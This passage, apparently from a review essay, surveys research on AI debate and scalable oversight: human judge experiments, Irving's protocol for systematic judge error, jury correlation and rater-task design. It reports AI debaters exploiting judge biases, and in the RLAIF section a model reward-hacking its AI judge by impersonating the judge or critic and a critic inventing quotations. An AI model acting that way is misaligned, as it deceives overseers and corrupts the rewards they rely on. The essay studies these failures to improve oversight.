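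The mainstream judges usually gave way when a consultant contradicted them, although belief bias would predict resistance. When they had the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, about 60% switched. When they had the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 77.5% switched, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Hearing an opponent argue the other side seems to have made them less likely to defer. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

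Debate helped less when judges were confidently wrong. Among judges who began with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence in it, a third changed to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, although the difference may be due to chance.

Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where zero is perfect. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always answered "50%" would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

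Only 68 participants judged the 896 sessions, so the sessions provide less independent evidence than 896 separate judges would. The participants' general views also made little difference to their initial accuracy. The results therefore show that debate can work with opinionated judges, but Carro and colleagues better test whether it works when judges' beliefs lead them to the wrong answer.

### Slanted arguments in detective stories

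Debaters in these experiments mostly argued straightforwardly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when a debater tries to exploit the judge. In debates about four detective stories with known culprits, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the stories.

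The researchers made one plain debate for each story and 16 slanted versions, in which they altered only one side's arguments. They used four types of slant: anchoring, faulty reasoning, jargon and extra length. The slant favoured the true side as often as the false one, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of the truth. Each of 369 people judged one of the 68 debates and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

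Slanting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used slanting and 49.7% when the second speaker used it. The 8.6-point estimate is half that difference, so moving the slanting from one side to the other changed about one verdict in six.

The estimated effects of the four types ranged from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for extra length. No single type had a statistically significant effect, and the experiment provides no evidence that one works better than another, since only about 75 people judged each type.

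In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker had the slant. In these raw figures, the slant helped the second speaker a lot but didn't help the first. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates, but it casts some doubt on the 8.6-point estimate, which depends on the slant helping both speakers about equally.

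The researchers also tested each slanted debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. We therefore can't tell from the result how much a typical long or jargon-filled argument would sway people. But training would also select arguments that win, so this selection makes the experiment more relevant to trained debaters. The experiment also suggests that some arguments that sway AI judges will sway people.

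About 30% of judges who saw a slanted debate correctly named the slanted side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, but were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). The slanted side was right half the time, so distrusting it led them away from the truth about as often as towards it. Judges who said they already knew about the type of bias involved were just as likely as others to follow it.

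### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, where the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker.

However, each story kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so the comparison is between two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first and two different stories in which it spoke second. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first two stories and 51% and 29% in the others, so the first two may have been easier. But judges chose the first speaker's suspect about 60% of the time in both pairs, which fits an advantage for going first. The researchers would have to run every story in both orders to confirm that advantage.

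Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence in their written explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This may point to a way to help judges, but 53 of those 56 judges had one of the two easier stories. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. In the one about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 who relied on it were right, compared with four of the 16 others.

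The necklace story shows how a cue can help or mislead. The thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while an innocent guest wore a baggy suit with big pockets. Judges who asked who had the opportunity to steal the necklace tended to pick that guest. Advice to look for physical evidence would have helped them, but the other stories give little sign that it would help in general.

### How debate can help and still leave a weakness

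In experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, debate made judges more accurate on average. Liu and colleagues found that the same kind of judge can be manipulated. These results are compatible, because a weakness that helps the true side as often as the false one has little effect on average accuracy.

Suppose judges are right 57.6% of the time after a plain debate, as in the main experiment on technology, and slanting has the same effect as in the detective stories. The log-odds of a correct judgment are 0.31 after a plain debate, and a slant adds or subtracts 0.37.

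| Who uses the slant | Expected share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Neither side, or both equally | 58% |
| Only the true side | 66% |
| Only the false side | 49% |
| One side, chosen at random | 57% |

The two numbers come from different tasks, so the results are only illustrative. But they show that an experimenter who looked only at average accuracy could miss the weakness. A developer should also report how often judges are right when only the false side has the advantage. To guarantee anything about the worst case, the developer would need theory as well as experiments.

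Some weaknesses in human judges matter less when both debaters can exploit them. If both write at length and use jargon, neither feature distinguishes the two sides, just as citations stopped distinguishing answers once nearly every answer had one. Two debaters can't have the same place in the speaking order within a single debate, but developers can run each debate in both orders and average the verdicts.

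A misconception is more dangerous because it helps only the side whose answer fits it. Michael and colleagues examined about two dozen wrong verdicts from debates between people and could assign more than one cause to each. In 29% of them, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. Rhetoric or style had won the judge over in only 8%. The sample is small, but the result fits the technology experiment, in which judges with a false belief were the most likely to be wrong after the debate.

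The gains also seem to depend on what a judge can check. Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment saw verified quotations and reached 88% accuracy. Khan and colleagues expected useful forms of debate to rely on such evidence, because otherwise a debater could invent a story in which the false answer is true. Judges of the detective debates had no verified quotations, and only about half were right even in the plain debates. But that experiment had no group that judged without a debate, so we can't tell whether debate helped.

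The experiments differ in the same way on whether confident judges deserve more weight. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, 94% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were correct. In the technology experiments, 75% of verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were correct. In the detective stories, judges who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, so weighting votes by confidence wouldn't have helped. Checkable evidence probably explains only part of this difference, because Khan and colleagues also trained their judges and kept the best 21 of 30, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

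### Training debaters against human judges

None of these experiments trained debaters on human verdicts, and the closest evidence comes from AI judges. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), models learned by debating copies of themselves. An AI judge was right on 65.7% of the harder questions after a debate and 56.7% after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues mention later work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

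AI judges may be a poor guide to how people would judge debates. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debates, though the drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of people who actually held such beliefs rose from 20% to 44%.

A researcher in the heuristics-and-biases programme would expect trained debaters to find errors that most people share. Later versions of the debaters would beat earlier ones more and more often, but judges' accuracy would level off or fall, especially on questions where misconceptions are common. New judges would fall for the same arguments, and warning them would help little.

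Gigerenzer's school would first ask what judges can check and whether they find out who was right. If judges see verified quotations and learn the correct answer after each debate, they should come to rely on the quotations and stop paying attention to length and jargon. Training debaters to win would then make judges more accurate, because the best way to win would be to find good evidence. Without checkable evidence or feedback, this school, like the other side, would expect trained debaters to mislead judges. The two sides therefore disagree most about judges who have both checkable evidence and feedback.

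An experiment could settle this by training debaters over several rounds on human verdicts under four conditions, with and without verified quotations, and with and without feedback to the judges. Half of the questions should involve a common misconception. The researchers would run every debate in both speaking orders and use new judges at each stage, who would first practise under the same condition. If judges' accuracy fell as training went on even with both quotations and feedback, that would favour the heuristics-and-biases account. If accuracy rose with both but fell in the other three conditions, that would favour Gigerenzer's account. A rise in all four would suggest that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues proposed, even when judges have little evidence or feedback.

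Such an experiment would need many more judges than any so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 68%, the researchers would need about 560 independent verdicts in each condition before training and another 560 after, or nearly 4,500 in total. Training the debaters would take far more verdicts, so in practice they would learn mostly from a reward model fitted to human verdicts. The researchers would have to keep testing that model against new human judges, or they might measure its errors instead of people's.

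## Debate protocols that allow for systematic judge error

Even an experiment of that size would only show how judges did against the debaters it trained. Other debaters might find judge errors that these missed. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for rules that would stop a false claim from winning even when judges make systematic errors and nobody knows where those errors are.

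### The judge as an oracle

The mathematical theory of debate starts with a computation that would answer a hard question safely but is too large to run in full. This computation is typically a tree in which the main question splits into smaller questions, and those split again until the questions at the ends of the branches, called leaves, are simple enough for a person to answer. A debate avoids most of this work because the two AI systems follow only the branch they disagree about.

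Irving treats the person as an oracle, which in computer science is a component that answers questions and whose inner workings the theory ignores:

H : X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Distributions are used because people are inconsistent, so the same judge might call a piece of code safe nine times out of ten and unsafe the tenth time. The computation can handle this noise by repeating the question, but it can avoid a systematic error only by reaching its conclusion through different questions.

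Earlier theory simply assumed that the computation would be safe with real people as the oracle, errors included. Irving thinks this asks too much. He starts instead with a computation that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones, and adds an explicit assumption about the systematic ones:

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

If ε is 0.01, the judge is wrong about at most 1% of questions, but the assumption doesn't specify which ones. Irving leaves errors to other methods when developers know which questions cause them. For example, a developer who knows that judges misread medical probabilities could require debaters to state them as counts of patients.

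### What a winning argument must survive

In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob first fixes a classifier, R, that marks every possible question as rejected or not. R may reject at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ. Whenever the debate then reaches a rejected question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

If the assumption about errors holds, Bob can reject every question that the judge gets wrong. If Alice's claim is false and looks true only because of the judge's errors, Bob replaces those answers with correct ones and Alice loses. But he can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that holds up whichever fraction of the answers he changes. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

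With a million equally likely questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers. Each question asks whether a model's advice in one situation is harmful, and Alice claims that fewer than 5% of the answers are yes. If the judge would find harm in 2% of the situations, Bob can raise the figure only to 3%, and Alice wins. If the judge would find it in 4.5%, Bob can raise it to 5.5%, and Alice loses even if her claim is true. The protocol rejects some true claims in this way to protect against false ones. Alice's position is much worse if her claim rests on a 50-step proof and the judge has to accept every step, because Bob then needs to overwrite only one answer to defeat it.

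Bob can't write R down because it covers every possible question. Irving instead saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters receive the main question. Anyone can ask Cliff whether R rejects a question, and he returns to his saved state each time, so the course of the debate can't change his answers. Before the debate begins, the developers draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many, which requires no human answers. In a sample of 10,000 questions, Cliff would reject about 100 if his rejection rate were 1% and about 200 if it were 2%.

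Cliff has to know in advance which questions will matter anywhere in the tree, and Irving admits this could be very hard. He considered building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how to do that when different branches rely on the same questions. The protocol's guarantees are also less clear when the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do.

### Ordinary questions and debaters' questions

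The assumption and Bob's limit both depend on the distribution μ. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. The two may have little in common. A judge who errs on 1% of a million ordinary questions gets 10,000 of them wrong. If trained debaters steer every debate to one of those 10,000, the judge is wrong every time, even though a test on ordinary questions would still show 99% accuracy.

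A simple bound connects the two distributions. If no question comes up more than c times as often in debates as it does ordinarily, then

error rate in debates ≤ c × ε

If c is 5, meaning that debaters ask any given question at most 5 times as often as people ordinarily would, a judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions is wrong about at most 5% of the debaters' questions. In the extreme case, the debaters ask each of the 10,000 bad questions 100 times as often as people ordinarily would, so the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. Training can raise c, because a debater who finds a question that the judge gets wrong has a reason to ask it again.

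Irving's ε therefore describes a judge in a particular environment, much as cue validity does for Gigerenzer's school. AI judges' errors also depend on the task. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that a large, expensive model solved a task about intervals in only one of three attempts, and praised a faulty answer that contained a misconception like its own. A smaller model solved the task all three times and resisted attempts to game its judgment. Neither model could solve a second task, about durations, and on that task the defence under study, in which judges commit to their own answer first, made matters worse. Three attempts per task are very few, but the results show how a developer who chooses a judge for its general ability can choose the wrong one for a particular job.

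### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, raised two problems in a comment on Irving's post. One is how to measure ε, since many questions that developers want people to answer have no independent source of correct answers. Irving replied that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time could produce better answers to compare with the judge's. This approach requires knowing μ, which he accepts is hard.

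Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful for the task, then lower it a little. He called this option less than amazing. It gives as much protection as possible while keeping the protocol useful, but that may not be enough. If the protocol is useful only up to an ε of 2% and the judge is wrong about 4% of questions, Bob can't correct all the errors and the guarantee fails.

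Dai also asked which arguments could survive Bob's changes, and offered a pessimistic analogy in which an oracle replaces the person. The oracle can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do in every case. The debate is about one program, and Alice can't prove the answer herself. Because that program and all related ones are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about them, and Alice then loses even when she is right.

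Dai wasn't sure whether Bob can choose R after seeing the main question. Irving's protocol introduces the question before it saves Cliff, which suggests Bob can. Making Bob choose earlier would weaken this attack, but he would then have to foresee the judge's mistakes on every topic.

Irving's reply didn't address the analogy. Its force depends on the choice of μ, as the 50-step proof shows when ε is 1%.

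| Questions used to set both the error rate and Bob's limit | What the developer must assume about the judge | What Bob can do to a sound proof |
|---|---|---|
| A million ordinary questions, including the 50 steps | Wrong about at most 10,000 of them | Overwrite any step, so Alice loses |
| Only the 50 steps, each equally likely | Right about every step, since a single step is already 2% | Overwrite nothing, so Alice wins |

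With ordinary questions, the assumption is believable but Bob is too powerful. With the debaters' own questions, sound arguments can win, but only because the developer has assumed that the judge gets the relevant questions right. The worst combination would be to measure the error rate on ordinary questions but base Bob's limit on the 50 steps, because the judge could be wrong about a step and Bob couldn't correct it. Intermediate choices of μ may work better, but Irving's post doesn't identify one.

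### Judge hacking and juries

Researchers use the term judge hacking for cases where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata called for ways to prevent it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), a paper posted on SSRN. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. It also treats average accuracy as insufficient, because a protocol has to withstand any claim a hostile debater can reach.

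The case for juries rests on simple arithmetic. If each of three judges is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote among three judges who err independently raises accuracy to 64.8% if each judge is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to 35.2% if each is right 40% of the time. Voting doesn't change accuracy if all three judges always make the same mistakes.

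A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which of these cases applies. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on straightforward questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones, with equal numbers of each, and that their errors on any one question are independent.

| Questions | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 90% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Misleading | 30% | 22% | 13% |
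| All | 60% | 59% | 56% |

These judges are right 60% of the time on average, but voting makes them slightly less accurate. Voting also makes hacking easier, because a debater who always steers towards misleading questions would beat one judge 70% of the time and a jury of seven 87% of the time. Adding similar judges helps only if the protocol keeps debaters away from such questions.

A jury loses most of its advantage over a single judge well before its members' errors become identical. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a model in which some questions are harder for every judge, and a correlation ρ sets how widely the difficulty varies. In this model, a jury of three judges who are each right 60% of the time is right 63.5% of the time when ρ is 0.1 and only 60.8% when ρ is 0.5. For juries formed by sampling the same AI judge several times,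 the paper estimates ρ at 0.66 to 0.97 on one benchmark. The formula that assumes independent judges missed these juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while the correlated version missed by 0.8.

For the smallest model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have, so using several companies' models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Human juries have the same weakness, as seen in the technology debates, where some groups shared a misconception.

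Discussion may make some AI juries less accurate. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a true general belief and others a false one, then let them deliberate after a debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. In panels of seven with a mix of models and demographic personas, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The difference seems to come from which judges change their answers when outnumbered. In the panels of identical models, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Requiring three identical models to reach a consensus lowered accuracy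 from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### Training debaters with an AI judge

Besides changing who judges, as juries do, developers can train a critic alongside the model, so that the search for flaws keeps up with the model's attempts to hide them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in that reward to earn it.

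The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the judge and didn't change during training. In the baseline, the judge saw only a solution by "Alice". In the debate version, it also saw a short critique by "Bob", played by the same model as Alice. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

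| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, a gain of two points. Its stability during training matters more. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, so a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely tied to correctness as before.

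The baseline model fooled the judge in crude ways, such as writing comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model hacked the judge even faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side, as human raters usually do in RLHF.

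Bob learned to hack the judge as well. In early trials with no word limit, he won almost every time by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop him from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations and errors. In this setting, letting Alice reply raised accuracy nearly to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply.

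In their blog post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence attorney who must argue a client's case regardless of guilt, and they keep only Alice's first answer when the model is deployed. As in Irving's protocol, an aggressive Bob means the developer loses some correct solutions but gains protection against wrong ones. This is a sensible trade if judges tend to be too lenient. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of AI judges' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats.

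All of these judges were AI models, and people may make different errors. An AI judge may also share the debaters' blind spots, since both of Kenton's models belong to the same family. Brown-Cohen and Kenton nevertheless expect AI judges to do most of the judging, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments). People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Human errors would affect fewer decisions, but each of those decisions would influence much more training. An auditor who shared the AI judge's misconceptions would approve the mistakes it had rewarded.

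### Measurements of people that the theory needs

Researchers first need to measure how often people are wrong about leaf questions. The human experiments on debate scored verdicts on whole debates, and judges got between 12% and about half of them wrong. With an ε that large, Bob could overwrite so many answers that few arguments would survive. Leaf questions should be easier than whole debates, but this needs to be tested separately. If a judge made no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen leaf questions, researchers could be 95% confident that the judge's error rate on such questions was below 0.1%. They would still need a more reliable panel to supply the correct answers.

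The questions should come from trained debaters. Irving points out that developers can always read the induced distribution from the debaters' behaviour, but may not know the natural one. However, the induced distribution changes as the debaters learn, so a measurement may not hold after further training. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, adds that people make more errors when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes those errors in a particular direction. Researchers would therefore have to measure ε under the conditions in which judges work, with debaters who are trying to win.

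In its cognitive science agenda, AISI asks for experiments on stability, the property that small changes in the inputs don't produce drastically different results. Suppose an argument holds only if a judge answers 20 questions correctly, and the errors are independent. With 99% accuracy on each question, the judge gets all 20 right 82% of the time. If a slight change in wording lowers that accuracy to 97%, the chance of getting all 20 right falls to 54%. Researchers could reword single questions in real debates and record how often the final verdict changes.

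The agenda also calls for a human test of cross-examination, the technique behind Cliff. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language and later changing what they meant by it. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent ask an earlier copy of the debater what a statement meant. Researchers can't save and restore a person's mental state, so they can only approximate the method with human debaters, but they could run it properly with AI debaters and human judges.

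Another problem in those experiments was the obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning with a flaw that is very hard to find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address it with a protocol in which one system, the prover, breaks a claim into parts and another, the estimator, judges how likely each part is to be true. Their guarantee depends on a stability assumption. AISI wants researchers to try the protocol with human participants. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that the trained AI systems they tested with this protocol learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, instead of behaving as the theory predicts for ideal players.

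Both sides of the rationality debate could reduce ε by predicting some of the questions that judges will get wrong. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme could flag leaf questions that resemble known traps, such as the Linda problem, and Gigerenzer's school could flag those on which judges' usual cues are misleading. If either set of predictions held up on new questions, developers could send the flagged questions to specialists, and Bob would need to overwrite fewer of the judge's answers.

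## How the design of a rating task changes raters' accuracy

Gigerenzer's school would try rewriting difficult questions before sending them to specialists. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) proposed shifting from studying human errors to "human engineering", meaning helping people reason well without teaching them anything. For oversight, this suggests that changing the task should work better than correcting the rater. Designers can change the cues raters see, the feedback they get, or the effort a good answer takes.

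### Counts instead of percentages

Suppose a monitor, a program that checks a model's outputs for faults, comes with this description: 1% of outputs are faulty, and the monitor flags 80% of faulty outputs and 9.6% of sound ones. How likely is it that a flagged output is faulty? In an older study with almost the same numbers, about mammograms and breast cancer, 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts it far lower:

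P(faulty | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Here is the same problem in counts. Of 1,000 outputs, 10 are faulty. The monitor flags 8 of these and 95 of the 990 sound ones, so 8 of its 103 flags, or 7.8%, are correct. Gigerenzer's school calls such numbers natural frequencies, meaning counts of cases as a person would encounter them. The reviewer only has to add 8 and 95, then divide 8 by the total, and doesn't need to think about how rare faults are because the counts already reflect it.

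Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 Salzburg students 15 problems of this kind, each once in percentages and once in counts. They accepted an answer only if it was exact and the student's written working showed a valid method. Some versions gave only the two numbers needed, which for the monitor would be the share of all outputs that it flags (10.3%) and the share of all outputs that are both flagged and faulty (0.8%).

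Later studies found the same effect in other groups. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports that switching to counts roughly doubled managers' accuracy. In a study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), physicians got 46% of diagnostic problems right with counts. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), a meta-analysis of twenty years of experiments, found much lower averages.

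| Who answered | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students, full problem | 16% | 46% |
| Salzburg students, short version | 28% | 50% |
| Managers | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| Meta-analysis average | 4% | 24% |
| Meta-analysis average, with a visual aid | 26% | 47% |

About three quarters of people still fail to solve Bayesian reasoning problems with counts alone. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) studied these failures in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* and found that many participants turned the counts back into percentages before calculating.

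Natural frequencies also have to come from a sample in which faults are as rare as they are in practice. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 faulty outputs and 100 sound ones, and it flags 80 of the faulty outputs and about 10 of the sound ones. A reviewer who reads that 80 of 90 flags were right will expect 89% of flags to be right in use, when the true figure is still 7.8%.

Counts also become unwieldy when there are many signals, although Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) found in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that they still improve reasoning in problems with more than one cue. A full table for ten yes-or-no monitors would need 2,048 counts, and one for 20 would need over two million.

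### Better wording or better training

Presenting evidence as counts makes it easier to use without changing it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted the improvement from their theory before they ran the experiment, so the ecological school deserves credit for it. Whether changing the format works better than teaching the person is a separate question, and *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews experiments relevant to it.

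In one training study, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put percentages into Bayes's rule and others to redraw the problem as counts. Both groups started with almost no correct answers. After training, the rule group got about 60% correct and the counts group 75% to 90%. Five weeks later the rule group had fallen to about 20%, while the counts group had kept its gains. But when the researchers rewarded good performance, people who had learned the rule stayed at about 70%, partly because some of them practised. In a study of South Korean medical students, both kinds of training led to about 86% correct answers, and students who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it than with counts.

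These results are well above the 24% average for people who simply receive a problem in counts. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and problems, but it doesn't suggest that a better format makes training unnecessary. The most successful method in Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's experiment combined the two by training people to convert problems into counts themselves.

The two camps also disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer's school thinks the mind is suited to counts because people meet events one at a time. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition think counts help by showing which group contains which, as Tversky and Kahneman argued about the Linda problem. If so, other ways of showing this should also work. The meta-analysis supports that prediction: adding a visual aid to a percentage problem helped about as much as switching to counts. In a study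 by Sirota and colleagues, as described by Fenwick and colleagues, students trained with diagrams on problems worded either as chances or as frequencies. Both groups improved greatly, and the evidence favoured no difference between them. A developer who can't easily supply counts could therefore use a diagram instead.

Neither will help much with most rating work. A reviewer can use counts to interpret a monitor's flag because someone has already measured the monitor's error rates, but a rater comparing two essays has no such rates to express as counts.

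### Showing the model's two best answers

Raters in that position might benefit more from suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help on questions about science, long texts, factual claims and possible deception by an AI assistant. They chose questions on which the AI model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence, because a developer would most want a person's opinion on those. In one condition, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the model split each question into an average of nine subtasks and gave raters the ones on which it had low confidence. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

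| Help | All 122 questions | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two best answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, but only the first increase was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, and report that raters adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong. They also noticed that raters tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, which is consistent with anchoring.

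But raters who saw the suggestions did no worse on the questions the model got wrong, and if anything did slightly better, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Although only one of the two gains was statistically significant, the 12-point gap between them could be due to chance, judging by the published margins of error. The overall result is more discouraging than the asymmetry, because raters with the suggestions got 38.3% right and the model alone got 37.7%. A developer would have done about as well by accepting the model's answers without using raters.

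There was no such asymmetry when the question was split into subtasks, but raters were slightly less accurate overall than those without help. Xu and colleagues suggest that subtasks carry less risk of overreliance because raters answered them without seeing the model's answers. However, in their description of the method, the screen displayed the model's proposed answer next to each subtask.

Accuracy also differed sharply between kinds of question, which the average does not show. On the 17 conversations where raters had to decide whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously, the subtask method got every answer wrong. The model's subtasks covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none addressed the assistant's behavior. Without those conversations, accuracy was about 25% with no help, 31% with subtasks and 33% with two answers. The subtask method did well on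 long texts and on questions made up of separate facts, and badly on graduate-level science.

The suggestions add a cue and save effort, because checking a proposed answer against a long text is faster than finding one. Subtasks also save effort, but they change the question the rater answers. Neither camp had made a definite prediction about subtasks. The deception result does support the ecological point that people can only use the cues a task gives them, and here the AI model's output determined which cues raters saw.

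### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly which cues help. The researchers built a fact-checking program at Google DeepMind that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. They could show raters some parts of its output and hide others. The raters judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different kinds of help. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower and its verdict was right 60.5% of the time.

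| What raters saw | All sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (inferred from the other figures) |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

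Jain and colleagues define overreliance as doing worse than unaided raters on the sentences the checker gets wrong. Raters overrelied when they saw the verdict together with the reasoning and evidence, or together with the confidence level. Warnings that the checker might be wrong didn't prevent this. Raters who saw only the verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, did not do significantly worse, but the largest drop among these groups was almost the same size as the smallest significant drop, at about eight points each.

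Only quotations with search results significantly improved overall accuracy. This result should be treated with some caution because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with one baseline. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still differ this much from the baseline about one time in five. A follow-up experiment with 264 people supports the finding, as raters who saw the quotations were right 75.1% of the time, but some of these raters had practised in earlier rounds.

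If the effects in the table also held for easier sentences, showing raters everything would produce more correct ratings than hiding the verdict once the checker was right more than about 74% of the time. But raters would also accept more of the checker's mistakes, which developers usually employ them to catch.

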